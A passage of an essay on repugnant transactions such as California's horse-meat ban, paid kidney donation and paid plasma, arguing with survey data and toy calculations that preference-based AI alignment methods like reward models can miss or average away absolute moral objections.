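# Repugnant transactions and the values that preference-based AI alignment misses

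## What repugnant transactions and preference-based alignment are

In economics, a repugnant transaction is an exchange that the parties want but that other people think should not be allowed, even though it does not measurably harm them. One example is the sale of horse meat for human consumption in California. In November 1998, the state's voters passed Proposition 6, which made it a crime to slaughter horses for people to eat or to sell the meat for that purpose. It won 59.4 percent of the vote, according to the ballot record at UC Law SF (1998). The measure also banned shipping horses out of the state for the same purpose, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 6* (1998).

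The 4.7 million voters didn't need a law to avoid eating horse meat themselves, so they were voting on what other people could eat. Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, the essay that gave economists the term "repugnant transaction", points out that the law has nothing to do with food safety, and that killing a horse remained legal, as (apparently) did selling horse meat for pet food. The case is slightly less clear-cut than he suggests, because the campaign also told voters, in the California Secretary of State's voter guide (*Argument in Favor of Proposition 6*), that slaughterhouses killed these horses cruelly. Still, a concern about cruelty alone would more naturally lead to rules on how horses are slaughtered than to a ban that applies only when people will eat the meat.

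Votes like this one matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most of the technical work starts from preferences, meaning what people choose or which of two options they say they like. A diner's order is clearly a preference of this kind, but an objection to somebody else's order is harder to classify. A system that learned only from diners and restaurants would have no data on the majority that closed the market.

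### What makes a transaction repugnant

Roth, who shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics for his work on designing markets, has tightened his definition of a repugnant transaction. In 2007 he described trades that have willing suppliers and demanders but that other people's aversion constrains or prevents. In a July 2026 interview on The New Bazaar, *Sex, Drugs, and Death*, he added that measurable harms to the objectors are hard to identify. His host, drawing on Roth's new book *Moral Economics*, noted that the objectors may never hear of the trade they want to stop. On another podcast, SIEPR's *Morality, money and markets*, Roth said that objectors give their reasons in moral terms. He gave the example of same-sex marriage, whose opponents did not expect to have to marry someone of their own sex. Stanford's *What happens when markets collide with morality?* reports that the book also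 distinguishes repugnance from disgust. For example, someone may find oysters disgusting without wanting to close the oyster bar.

The examples in Roth's 2007 essay include cadavers, live-donor kidneys, indentured servitude, mercenaries, adoption, surrogacy, prostitution, blasphemy, life insurance, short selling, interest on loans, pollution permits, ticket scalping, the sale of church offices, vote buying, and dwarf-tossing, in which a large person pays to throw a small one. Some of these have become less acceptable over time, and others more. Europeans once commonly paid for passage to America by selling years of their labour, an agreement no American court would now enforce. Lending at interest was once considered a sin and is now ordinary business, though Islamic law, as commonly interpreted, still forbids it.

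People often object to one practice and accept a similar one. Many places ban dwarf-tossing, yet wife-carrying, a race in which men carry women over an obstacle course, has a world championship. Companies treat a vendor's kickback to a purchasing agent as corruption but let the same agent keep frequent-flier miles. Roth concludes that repugnance is hard to predict, which matters for any system that must infer people's objections from similar cases instead of asking them.

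Dwarf-tossing is also the case in which Roth finds the fewest factors other than repugnance, and it shows how ambiguous the phrase "not measurably harmed" can be. A French performer sued to keep his job after towns banned the sport. He argued that dignity consists in having a job, but he lost before the Council of State in 1995 and then before the United Nations Human Rights Committee. As Roth reads the rulings, both bodies held in effect that the sport damaged human dignity, a good that belongs to everyone. By that reasoning, the sport does harm outsiders, but in a way nobody can measure.

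Some things that people accept as gifts or in-kind exchanges become repugnant when somebody adds money. Roth's examples include loans, which people admired when they were free but condemned when they carried interest, and adoption, where the law forbids paying the birth mother. When he wrote, women in Massachusetts and California could sell their eggs for fertilisation but could only donate them for research. Sometimes people object to the amount of money, as when a shop raises its prices after a hurricane. Exchanges can also be repugnant when no money is involved. When Roth and his colleagues designed a system for assigning children to Boston's public schools, officials rejected a version that would have let two families swap the priority each had through an older sibling. Both families would have gained, but the officials felt that sibling priority should not be traded.

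Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026), in *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, distinguish voluntary exchanges that people contest because of what changes hands, such as a kidney or a pregnancy, from those they contest because of the price, as with emergency supplies. They find that in both groups, public support for a policy depends on how people see the trade-offs between autonomy, fairness and efficiency. It also depends on whether an institution can separate compensation from allocation, that is, pay the supplier without letting the richest buyer go first.

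The usual grounds of objection are few:

- Exploitation: the seller agrees only because she is poor or desperate.
- Corruption of the good's meaning: a price turns something like a body part or a child into a mere object.
- Unfair access: the good goes to whoever can pay and not to whoever needs it.
- Harm to outsiders: the trade damages a neighbourhood, weakens a norm, or opens the way to worse trades.

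These claims are of different kinds, and evidence can bear on some of them. On exploitation, Jauernig and Brea Martínez-Collado (2026) asked Americans who gains and who loses when someone sells a kidney, a surrogate pregnancy or sex. Respondents mostly assumed that one side gains at the other's expense, but they often saw the seller as the winner, though less strongly than for ordinary goods. Concern about exploited sellers, which is prominent in the ethical debate, may therefore not be why the public objects to these transactions.

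### How preference-based alignment works

Preference-based alignment means making an AI system act to satisfy the preferences of one or more people. The idea comes from economics, where an observer infers a person's revealed preferences from what she does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices obey certain rules of consistency, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that she behaves as if maximising the average utility she expects.

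Real people are less consistent than that, so AI researchers usually assume a noisy version called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes choice *c* grows with the exponential of its expected utility:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c')])}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the choices, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. She chooses at random when β = 0 and almost never errs when β is large. If a menu has two dishes with utilities 2 and 1, she orders the better dish 73 percent of the time with β = 1 and more than 99 percent with β = 5. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning goals from behaviour, runs this calculation backwards. An observer who assumes β = 1 and sees her order the better dish 73 times in 100 infers that the utilities differ by one unit.

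For language models, developers rely more on stated preferences, the kind that people report when asked. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer *a* a single score *r(a)*, so that its scores predict the raters' marks. The link between scores and marks is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{\exp(r(a))}{\exp(r(a)) + \exp(r(b))}$$

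This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. Training on each comparison raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, by more when the reward model had them in the wrong order. In the last stage, the developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model but needs the same paired comparisons.

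Developers pool comparisons from many raters and fit one set of scores to all of them. This averages over people, which is easy to miss. Suppose California's voters had been the raters, choosing between "ban the sale" and "allow it". The best-fitting gap between the two scores would be the logarithm of 4,670,524 divided by 3,194,570, or about 0.38 in favour of the ban. One undecided person who chose the ban 594 times in 1,000 would produce the same gap. The scores therefore can't distinguish a divided electorate from an undecided individual, and they hold no information about how much either camp cared.

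### The four theses and their critics

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this outlook "preferentist" and describes it as a cluster of four theses. According to the paper, most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

| Thesis | Main criticisms |
|---|---|
| People's behaviour approximately maximises a utility function that represents their preferences. | People err in systematic ways. Some of their values have no common scale. Preferences come out of reasons and values and are not basic. |
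| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard. | Rationality does not require a complete ranking of all outcomes, and the theory is silent on which preferences are acceptable. |
| An AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences. | Preferences change over time, differ between contexts and depend on other people and on social norms. |
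| An AI system is aligned with many people if it acts to satisfy their aggregate preferences. | The total may not track welfare or what is morally acceptable, and it hides real disagreement about values. |

Three of these criticisms bear directly on repugnance. One is that a preference, mathematically, only orders two options and does not record why one ranks higher. Two shoppers may both avoid horse meat, one because it is tough and the other because she thinks no one should eat horses. Their purchases look the same, but only the second shopper wants a law against eating horses. Even in simpler cases, behaviour alone does not settle what a person's motives are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that favouring simple explanations of a person's choices cannot rule out that she systematically chooses what she likes least.

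Another criticism is that giving every option a single score assumes any two options can be ranked or tied, when some may be incomparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, but would not call them equal either. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites some experimental support for incomparability, in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

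The third is what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the "asocial" treatment of preferences. Rational choice theory usually takes a preference to be a person's judgement about what is best for herself, and alignment research has often adopted that reading. An objection to a stranger's trade is not that kind of judgement. The criticism is milder than it sounds, though, because the formulas also work without this reading. A utility function can include what other people eat, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss models in which one person's utility depends on other people's, or on social norms. They also accept that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks such as planning a trip. For anything broader, they would replace preferences with standards that the affected people negotiate for each role an AI system fills.

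Their argument is conceptual, wide in scope and, by their own account, brief on each point. It does not measure how common the preferentist outlook is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review by a team with members at Google, two universities and the OECD, scored 94 papers on value alignment against a list of questions about how they treat values. It found that 79 percent neither defined nor described "values". Preferences were used as a stand-in for values in 82 percent of the papers, while 9 percent started from principles, and 87 percent used some form of utility maximisation. Nine in ten did not specify whose values they were aligning to. Only 29 of the 94 gave the number of raters, which was usually below a hundred.

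Those figures probably overstate the case for the field as a whole. The reviewers collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known works, all about training on human preferences or closely tied to it, so a high share of preference-based papers was likely from the start. The coding was also not always reliable. Two readers agreed about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when readers always agree, was only 0.22. Kappa tends to run low when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was here. On preferences versus principles, kappa was higher, at 0.47. It is safer to conclude only that very little of the most cited work on preference training considered what a value might be other than a preference.

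### Three ways to miss an objection

An example with invented numbers shows where an objection can go uncounted. A sale is worth 60 points to the buyer and 40 to the seller, on a scale that allows comparison between people. A thousand outsiders oppose the sale, and each counts it as a loss of half a point if it goes ahead.

A system that maximises the score will help with the sale if it counts only the parties' preferences, which total +100. It will refuse if it applies the same formula to everyone's preferences, because the total is then 100 − 500 = −400.

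The first calculation left out the outsiders' objection because its method included no question about it. Watching the outsiders more closely would not have helped, since people usually buy the same things whether or not they object to what strangers buy. Paid raters' judgments can have the same gap. If raters are told to pick the reply that better helps a user write an advertisement, their ratings will show which advertisement is better written, but not whether the product should be on sale.

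Asking outsiders is not always enough, because the answer format may give them no way to express their objection. Suppose the thousand outsiders must choose between a sale at $10,000 and a sale at $20,000, with no option for "neither". Perhaps 700 pick the higher price because they think the seller should at least get a decent amount. The data then contain a clear preference for expensive sales and no objection at all. The half-point losses from before can also misrepresent an objection. They add up to 500, so if the parties' gain rises from 100 to 600, the total turns positive and the sale proceeds. That is right for outsiders who merely dislike the trade. Some of them, however, may hold what psychologists call a protected value, one that a person says may not be traded for any amount of another good. They would still object if the gain rose to 600, and no finite loss can represent that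 objection.

An objection can also be *averaged away*, even when the system asks about it and people express it in full. If the system surveys another 100,000 people who each mildly like having the option and gain a hundredth of a point from it, they add 1,000 points, and the total rises from −400 to +600. Being outweighed is not in itself a wrong, since in any disagreement somebody's view has to give way. But an uncontroversial bicycle sale in which the buyer and the seller gain 300 points each also scores +600. Anyone who sees only the total, including a system trained on it, can't tell that a thousand people thought one of those sales should never happen. Averaging can also hide the views of people who would allow a transaction, such as the 40.6 percent in California who would have let their neighbours eat horse.

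These failures are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. A better question fixes the first, and a richer answer format fixes the second. Neither helps when an objection disappears as the answers are combined, and surveying more people may make it even harder to detect.

A preference method can still capture an objection. In the example, the version that asked everyone detected it and acted on it. A developer could ask raters whether an assistant should help with a given sale at all, and train on the replies. Proposition 6 was a crude yes-or-no survey of stated preferences about what other people eat, and it turned the objection into criminal law. Counting votes in the same way would have recorded objections to same-sex marriage just as accurately. Whether a method should count such objections is a moral question that more data on preferences will not answer.

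## Paying people for kidneys

Surgeons in the United States performed 27,573 kidney transplants in 2025, and more than 90,000 people were still waiting for one, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* by UNOS, a nonprofit that serves the country's transplant system. Living donors gave 6,521 of those kidneys, and deceased donors gave the rest. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that the number of deceased kidney donors fell from 15,937 to 15,274 in 2025.

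People also join the list faster than surgeons can give them transplants. OPTN/SRTR, the national transplant registry, counted a record 49,249 adults who joined in 2024. That year, 3,743 candidates died while on the list, and another 4,901 came off it because they had become too sick for a transplant.

A healthy person can stay healthy with one kidney, so the shortage is of willing donors. Economists tend to blame it on a price fixed at zero. Gary Becker and Julio Elías estimated in 2007 that paying donors $15,000 to $30,000 would eliminate the American waiting list within a few years. But the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 makes it a crime, punishable by fines and prison, to transfer an organ for "valuable consideration", though donors may accept money for expenses such as travel. Nearly every other country also bans payment, with Iran the one exception.

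### Swapping kidneys without money

Many patients know someone who is willing to give them a kidney but isn't a compatible donor. For example, a husband with type A blood who needs a kidney can't ordinarily use one from his wife if she has type B. If another couple has the same problem with the blood types reversed, each wife can give a kidney to the other's husband, and both men get a transplant.

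This is called kidney exchange, and Roth helped to organise it in New England with the economists Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver. Three pairs of patients and donors can also swap in a ring. A donor with no particular patient in mind can start a chain by giving to a patient whose own willing donor then gives to somebody else. In Britain, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Section 5 Kidney Activity* records 97 transplants from two-way and three-way swaps in 2023–24, about a tenth of all kidney transplants from living donors. Another 48 people gave a kidney to a stranger, and 102 patients got transplants as a result.

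Each wife in the example gets her husband's transplant, something very valuable, in return for her kidney. Roth reports that the transplant profession still came to accept such in-kind exchanges. If the two husbands had each paid a compatible stranger $30,000 instead, two men would again have a new kidney and two healthy people would have one fewer. The operations could be identical, but in the United States the buyers and sellers would all have broken the law.

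The objection must therefore be to how the kidney changes hands, and a system that scored only the medical results would miss it. The comparison is imperfect, because payment would also change who donates. Fewer donors would be spouses and more would be people who badly need $30,000, which is what many objectors oppose.

### What money adds

Some objections to payment would survive any regulation, including higher prices and better-run clinics. Pope John Paul II praised organ donation but called the sale of organs morally unacceptable, on the ground that using the body as an object violates a person's dignity. By contrast, Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, an authority on Jewish law whom Roth also cites, held that someone who sells a kidney to save a life does a good deed, even if he would not have given it for nothing. But he thought the community should examine its conscience for letting anyone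 become so desperate. On this view, the wrong is the seller's poverty, which a ban on sales does not relieve.

Others worry that money puts pressure on the poor. When a group of transplant specialists proposed giving donors insurance, expenses and $5,000 for their pain and suffering, a critic replied that $5,000 might be several months' pay for somebody on the minimum wage. But unpaid donors can also be under pressure, including from their own families. Ghods and Savaj, writing about Iran's system in 2006, argued that access to paid strangers had made patients' relatives less likely to be coerced into donating.

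Iran lets living donors receive payment under a regulated programme. Ghods and Savaj reported that the programme had eliminated the country's waiting list by 1999. If so, payment can raise supply enough to meet registered demand, at least in one country. But the worry about exploitation concerns how sellers fare afterwards, and an empty waiting list is not evidence of that.

Some people also fear that a legal market would hurt those who never wanted to sell. Lenders might accept kidneys as collateral, or a welfare office might count an unsold kidney among an applicant's assets. This is a prediction of ordinary harm, so evidence could support or refute it, and a law could forbid those uses.

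For readers who find none of this persuasive, Roth points out that most of the arguments for letting people sell a kidney would also apply, in principle, to a living person who wanted to sell his heart. Someone who accepts the kidney sale but not the heart sale also believes there are limits to what people should be allowed to sell.

### A survey of 2,666 Americans

*Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) surveyed 2,666 American adults in late 2017 to find out how common such limits are and whether people abandon them if enough lives are at stake. (Julio Elias had also made the estimate with Becker.) The sample matched the population by age, sex, education and ethnicity. Respondents first read about kidney failure, the risks to donors, the shortage and the ban. To make the answers seem to matter, the researchers said they would send the results to members of Congress and the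 health secretary.

They then assigned each respondent at random to one of eight systems for paying donors. The systems combined three features:

- The payer was either the patient who received the kidney or a public agency. If the agency paid, it also allocated the kidneys by medical urgency, match, waiting time and similar rules.
- The payment was either cash or a choice of tax credits, tuition vouchers, loan repayment and retirement contributions.
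- The amount was either $30,000 or $100,000.

Each respondent chose five times between the current system and the paid system they had been assigned. In the first choice, the paid system would produce 19,000 transplants a year, about as many as now and half of what patients needed. The number then rose in steps to 38,000, enough for everyone. Across the five choices, the paid system would meet 0, 14, 25, 38 and 50 percentage points more of annual demand than the current one.

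On average, 57 percent of respondents supported paying donors even if it produced no extra transplants, and 70 percent did if it met the whole need. The amount and form of payment made no significant difference to support, but who paid made a large one. As the number of extra transplants grew, support rose from 64 to 77 percent when a public agency paid, and from 49 to 63 percent when the patient paid. A system in which patients paid and the shortage ended was therefore about as popular as one in which an agency paid and the shortage stayed the same.

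These averages combine people who answered in very different ways. The table sorts respondents by their five answers. The columns for each payer pool four systems apiece, using the shares in Elias, Lacetera and Macis, in *Appendix for Paying for Kidneys?*

| Answers to the five questions | Everyone | Agency pays | Patient pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes at every gain | 46% | 52% | 39% |
| No at every gain | 21% | 15% | 28% |
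| No at first, yes once the gain is large enough | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| Yes at first, no at larger gains | 4.5% | 4% | 5% |
| No clear pattern | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Two-thirds of the respondents gave the same answer however many transplants were at stake. Only the 18 percent in the third row responded in line with a cost-benefit analysis. Almost 40 percent of these switchers supported payment at the first gain offered, while 15 percent did so only when the system would meet the entire need.

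The last two columns suggest that some people's absolute objection to payment for kidneys depends on who pays, so we can't conclude that a fifth of Americans rule out all payment. Respondents were assigned at random, so the people in these two columns should be alike on average, yet the share who always said no was almost twice as high when the patient paid. Roughly one respondent in eight therefore seems to have objected absolutely to patients buying kidneys but not to donors receiving money. The share who always refused was lowest, at 10 percent, for $30,000 in noncash benefits from an agency.

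Five refusals also don't prove that someone holds a protected value. In the simple model that guided the survey, a person adds up her feelings about the system itself and about the extra transplants. If she dislikes the system enough, she refuses at every gain up to 50 points, although some larger benefit might in theory have persuaded her. This hardly matters for kidneys, since no system can do better than meeting the whole need. It matters more to anyone who wants to express her objection as a formula and apply it to other cases.

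#### The moral ratings

About half the respondents also rated their assigned system and the current one from −10 to +10 on exploitation of donors, freedom of choice, undue influence, fairness to donors, fairness to patients, and human dignity. These ratings predicted support much better than anything else in the survey. The features of the system, the transplant gain, and the respondent's background together accounted for 5 percent of the variation in support. Adding the ratings raised this to 30 percent.

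The ratings also suggest why people dislike having patients pay. Respondents judged the system much less fair to patients when patients paid, by about 3 points on the slider, but who paid had no clear effect on whether they thought the system exploited donors. Once the researchers accounted for the ratings, the gap in support between the two payers shrank by almost half. This fits with Jauernig and Brea Martínez-Collado's finding that concern for exploited sellers may not be what drives the public's objections. About 30 percent of respondents saw exploitation even in the unpaid system, giving it a negative score for how it treats donors. But these are correlations, and a person who dislikes a system for some other reason may well rate it lower on every slider.

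Asking people about morality also changed their answers a little. A ten-point gain in transplants raised support by about 3 percentage points among respondents who did not see the sliders, and by about 2 among those who did. Elias and colleagues rightly stress that the two groups were similar overall, but this difference was statistically significant. The rate at which people appear to trade morals against lives therefore depends partly on what else is in the questionnaire.

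#### A dollar as a check on sincerity

Opposing a policy in a survey costs nothing, so the researchers added a choice with a dollar at stake. Each respondent could earn an extra dollar by letting the researchers donate another dollar to a foundation. For 80 percent of respondents, it was the American Transplant Foundation, which the researchers described as favouring wider compensation for donors. For the rest, it was the National Kidney Foundation, which opposed payment.

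Of the people who had rejected payment at every gain in transplants, 21.4 percent accepted the dollar donation to the foundation that favours compensation, compared with 42.9 percent of everybody else. Those with stronger moral concerns were also less willing to fund that foundation and more willing to fund the one opposed to payment. These differences between groups are decent evidence that the survey answers were sincere. Refusal alone is weak evidence, because more than half of the people who were not firm opponents also refused, and refusing could reflect distrust of an unfamiliar charity as easily as a principle. The test also doesn't show how many transplants it would take to change a person's mind.

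### Who disapproves

Firm opponents of payment differed from firm supporters more clearly in moral outlook than in demographics or politics. Women and men were about equally likely to refuse at every gain, and education made little difference. Politics mattered somewhat. Among firm opponents, 43 percent called themselves conservative on economic issues, against 34 percent of firm supporters. Firm opponents also scored lower on an index of values such as freedom, compassion and pragmatism, and were more likely to reject killing one member of a submarine's crew to save the others.

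An earlier survey gives similar evidence. *Kidneys for Sale* (Leider and Roth, 2010) asked a representative sample of Americans about several kinds of kidney market. People who disapproved also tended to disapprove of markets in other body parts and to distrust markets in general. Among opponents, these broad attitudes mattered at least as much as worries about the details of a policy. This is in slight tension with the 2017 survey, where who paid had a large effect. Both findings can be true if changing the details persuades people who are uneasy about patients buying kidneys but not a core group of opponents.

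Roth cites a telephone survey in which racial and ethnic minority respondents supported some incentives for donation more than white respondents did. People on low incomes also seemed more willing to accept certain payments. These are among the people a ban is meant to protect. Their support does not refute the worry about exploitation, since people in need can find a bad offer attractive, but it makes it harder to claim that the objection represents their views.

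Estimates of how many extra transplants people require before they accept payment also vary widely. *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2016) reports an earlier, similar experiment with 2,918 Americans recruited from an online job site. They chose among the unpaid system, a $20,000 payment from an agency and a $20,000 payment from the patient. The paper estimates that the median respondent would accept agency payments if they raised the kidney supply by about 6 percentage points of annual demand, and payments by patients if they raised it by about 30. In the later survey, a clear majority accepted agency payments even with no increase in supply, and almost half accepted payments by patients on the same terms. People in both studies preferred an agency to pay, but they required very different numbers of extra transplants, so a developer who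 used one study's estimate would build a different system from a developer who used the other's.

### The proposals before Congress

American legislators have so far found it much easier to remove costs from donors than to pay them. The PKD Foundation (2026), a charity for people with polycystic kidney disease, announced that in early December 2026 the Senate passed the Living Donor Protection Act by unanimous consent. The bill would remove insurance and medical leave barriers for living donors. According to EconoTimes' *GPO Record Lists No Senate Passage Action for Living Donor Bill* (2026), the American Society of Transplant Surgeons wants congressional leaders to include it in year-end legislation.

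A bill that would reward donors has made less progress. U.S. Congress' *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025) would give a refundable tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years to anyone who donates a kidney without knowing who will receive it. It would cover kidneys removed from 2027 through 2036. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists 30 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors, but the bill was still in committee as of July 2026. In *One minute ask*, a campaigner for the bill counts only 447 such donations in 2023.

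The bill avoids much of what respondents disliked in 2017. Taxpayers would fund the credit, so rich patients could not use it to get a kidney sooner, and the money would arrive too slowly to help someone pay an urgent debt. The programme would expire after ten years, and it would also provide the evidence that Elias and colleagues think many voters lack. They recommend pilot studies because nearly a fifth of respondents would base their view on how many transplants payment produces.

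These features change little for someone who objects to any payment. The bill's last clause states that the credit "shall not be treated as valuable consideration" under the 1984 Act. That would settle the legal question, but a donor would still gain $50,000 by donating. In the 2017 survey, between 10 and 16 percent of respondents rejected noncash rewards from a public agency at every gain, and different wording seems unlikely to win them over.

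### One curve from two populations

A hypothetical example shows how easily a preference method can miss such people. In a town of 1,000 voters, 500 favour paying kidney donors whatever the result. Another 200 oppose it whatever the result. They treat the matter as a side constraint, a rule that excludes certain actions regardless of their benefits. The other 300 oppose payment but will support it if it produces enough extra transplants. Half of them need a gain of 5,000 a year and half need 10,000.

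| Extra transplants a year | Always for | Switchers who say yes | Always against | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 150 | 0 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 0 | 80% |

A second town also has 1,000 voters, but they all have the same preferences. Each is evenly torn about payment if it brings no extra transplants, and favours it more as the gain grows. Their answers are noisy, as the Boltzmann formula assumes, so each voter has a 50 percent chance of saying yes with no gain, 65 percent with 5,000 extra transplants and 80 percent with 10,000. Nobody in this town has a side constraint, yet average support at each level of gain is the same as in the first town.

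A reward model fitted to the pooled answers would be the same for both towns. The gap between its scores for "pay donors" and "don't pay", calculated as for the horse-meat vote, is 0 with no extra transplants, 0.62 with 5,000 and 1.39 with 10,000. You can't tell from these gaps that 200 people in the first town would oppose payment however many transplants it added, or that 500 would accept it even if it added none.

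The mistake shows up when someone uses the scores to predict a new case. Suppose a proposal would produce 20,000 extra transplants. If the score keeps rising at the same average rate, it reaches about 2.8, which implies 94 percent support. This may be right in the second town. In the first, everyone who can be persuaded has already switched, so support stays at 80 percent. Someone relying on the scores would also conclude that enough extra transplants could offset any unpopular feature of a scheme. Elias and colleagues make a similar calculation, finding that having the patient pay reduces support by as much as a 57-point gain in transplants would increase it. This is a correct summary of the averages, but 57 points is more than the largest gain they offered, which was 50, and the calculation does not describe the 28 percent who refused at every gain when the patient paid.

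Even if the majority's view prevails in both towns, the best next step may differ. In the second town, more transplants will reassure everybody a little. In the first, a planner who wants to win over the holdouts would do better to ask what they object to, since some of them might accept the payments if they came from someone else.

The two towns are easy to tell apart if the same person answers more than once. In the first, 200 voters say no to all three questions. In the second, if each answer varies independently, the chance of three refusals is 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2, or 3.5 percent, so only about 35 voters would refuse every time. Elias and colleagues could identify their firm opponents because they asked everyone about all five gains. In a separate check, they asked each person about only one gain. Average support rose with the number of transplants in much the same way, but they could not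 have identified anyone who would always refuse. Pooling raters' answers in a reward model also hides these people, even if the developers questioned each person five times.

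## Paying people for blood plasma

Respondents to the kidney surveys only had to say what they would accept, whereas governments have acted on blood plasma. Their actions seem to conflict, because many of them forbid paying donors but import medicines made from the plasma of paid donors abroad.

Plasma is the liquid part of blood, which carries antibodies and clotting proteins. A machine draws the donor's blood, keeps the plasma and returns the cells, which takes one to three hours. Manufacturers then separate out the proteins to make medicines such as immunoglobulin, a concentrate of antibodies for people with certain immune, blood and neurological disorders. Lacetera and Macis (2018), in *Moral NIMBY-ism?*, cite a figure of 1,200 donations to treat one person with haemophilia for a year.

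### A ban at home and a supplier abroad

Australia, New Zealand, Britain, the Netherlands and France don't pay plasma donors. All five depend to some extent on paid donors in the United States and parts of the European Union, according to a Canadian review by Pant, Bagha and McGill. In Canada, each province decides whether to allow payment. Quebec banned it in 1994 and Ontario in 2014, while Saskatchewan allowed it. When Lacetera and Macis wrote, about 83 percent of the immunoglobulin used in Canada came from paid American donors.

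Jaworski, in *America's Plasma Contribution to the World*, estimates that centres in the United States still collected about 68 percent of the world's plasma in 2025, or 62.5 million litres, and that 48 percent of what they collected went to patients abroad. Jaworski, who teaches at Georgetown University, defends payment, but his estimate is close to that of a market research firm, whose *Global plasma collection* (Hotchko, 2026) puts North America's share at 66 percent in 2024. American exports of blood products were worth about $37 billion in 2023, more than exports of coal or gold (Texas Public Radio, 2025).

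The European Union is not self-sufficient in plasma, and it relies on paid donors for much of what it collects. According to Hotchko's figures, the EU's own plasma covered 77 percent of its immunoglobulin needs in 2024. Commercial companies, which attract donors with fees of 30 to 40 euros or more, collected 52 percent of that plasma, though they operate in only four member states. Non-profit organisations therefore met only about 37 percent of the need.

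France shows the conflict most clearly. Jaworski estimates that the country is short 1.5 million litres of plasma a year, and American plasma fills most of the gap. The French state also owns a company, LFB, that runs six plasma centres in the United States.

### What the purchases reveal

These purchases show that France prefers medicine made from paid donors' plasma to leaving patients untreated. They don't show whether France minds paying donors, though an observer who saw nothing else might conclude that it doesn't. To find out, the observer would have to see France choose between paid and unpaid plasma in the same quantity and at the same price, and no one can offer it that choice.

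A government that treated paying for plasma as wrong everywhere, whatever the benefit, would not buy medicines made from paid donors' plasma. Several explanations remain for why a government would import plasma while banning payment at home.

One possible explanation is hypocrisy: the government has no moral objection to payment and keeps the ban to avoid a political row. Another is that it objects only to payment at home, because it feels responsible for how its own institutions treat its own poor but not for American law. LFB's American centres are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Or the government may sincerely object to payment anywhere but give way when patients need treatment. In an interview with Thought Economics, Roth describes this kind of conflict between the moral intuitions that money should not intrude on donation and that we should not tolerate avoidable deaths.

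An example with made-up numbers shows why the trade data can't settle the matter. Suppose treating a country's patients is worth 100 points, and paying donors has a moral or political downside that depends on where they are paid.

| Reading | Cost of paying at home | Cost of buying from paid donors abroad | If imports stop | If unpaid plasma is on offer for 30 points more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypocrisy | 20 | 0 | Pays donors at home | Keeps buying paid plasma |
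| Objection only at home | 120 | 0 | Leaves patients untreated | Keeps buying paid plasma |
| Value that yields | 60 | 40 | Pays donors at home | Switches to unpaid plasma |

For now, every country in the table bans payment and imports. The countries would act differently only in the situations in the last two columns. Importing is worth 60 points to the country whose value yields, paying at home is worth 40, and leaving patients untreated is worth none.

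The table also shows a weakness in the most charitable reading. A country that objected to payment abroad as much as at home would gain nothing morally by importing plasma. An importing country must therefore think that buying from an existing paid system is less bad than creating one, or fear that payment would do some particular damage at home.

### What Canadians think

Lacetera and Macis asked a representative sample of 826 Canadians about a version of this problem. Each respondent read about plasma supply in either Canada or Australia, including the reliance on paid American donors. Some then said whether the country they had read about should allow payment, and the others said whether the United States should.

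Of the respondents asked about Canada, 72.6 percent favoured payment, compared with 78.7 percent of those asked about Australia and 76.4 percent of those asked about the United States. If many Canadians objected only to payment at home, the gap between Canada and the United States should have been much wider than four points. Each respondent judged only one country, so the survey can't identify the people who do think this way.

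The researchers also asked those who opposed payment in Canada to rate possible reasons from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the immorality of payment 69, the risk of attracting donors with transmissible diseases 68, and the statement that Canada could rely on imports only 36. Those who opposed payment in Australia rated the equivalent statement 46 on average, and Lacetera and Macis suggest that people may admit to this reason more readily when it concerns another country. Supporters of payment gave their highest ratings to securing the domestic supply.

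Opponents then said whether they would consider supporting payment if domestic plasma and imports together could not meet the need, a scenario close to the "imports stop" column of the table. Between 43.5 and 51 percent said yes, depending on the country. Lacetera and Macis conclude that about 15 percent of Canadians would reject payment even in a shortage. That figure is rough, since fewer than 200 people answered the question and "consider supporting" commits them to little. The question also did not mention how many patients would go without treatment, the kind of detail that swayed some respondents in the kidney survey.

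Nearly three-quarters of the respondents asked about Canada supported paying people for plasma, which most provinces banned. Legislatures passed the bans, and blood agencies arranged the supply. Canada is therefore not one agent with one set of values, and the decisions of its public, legislatures and blood agencies can conflict without anyone being a hypocrite.

### Testing Titmuss

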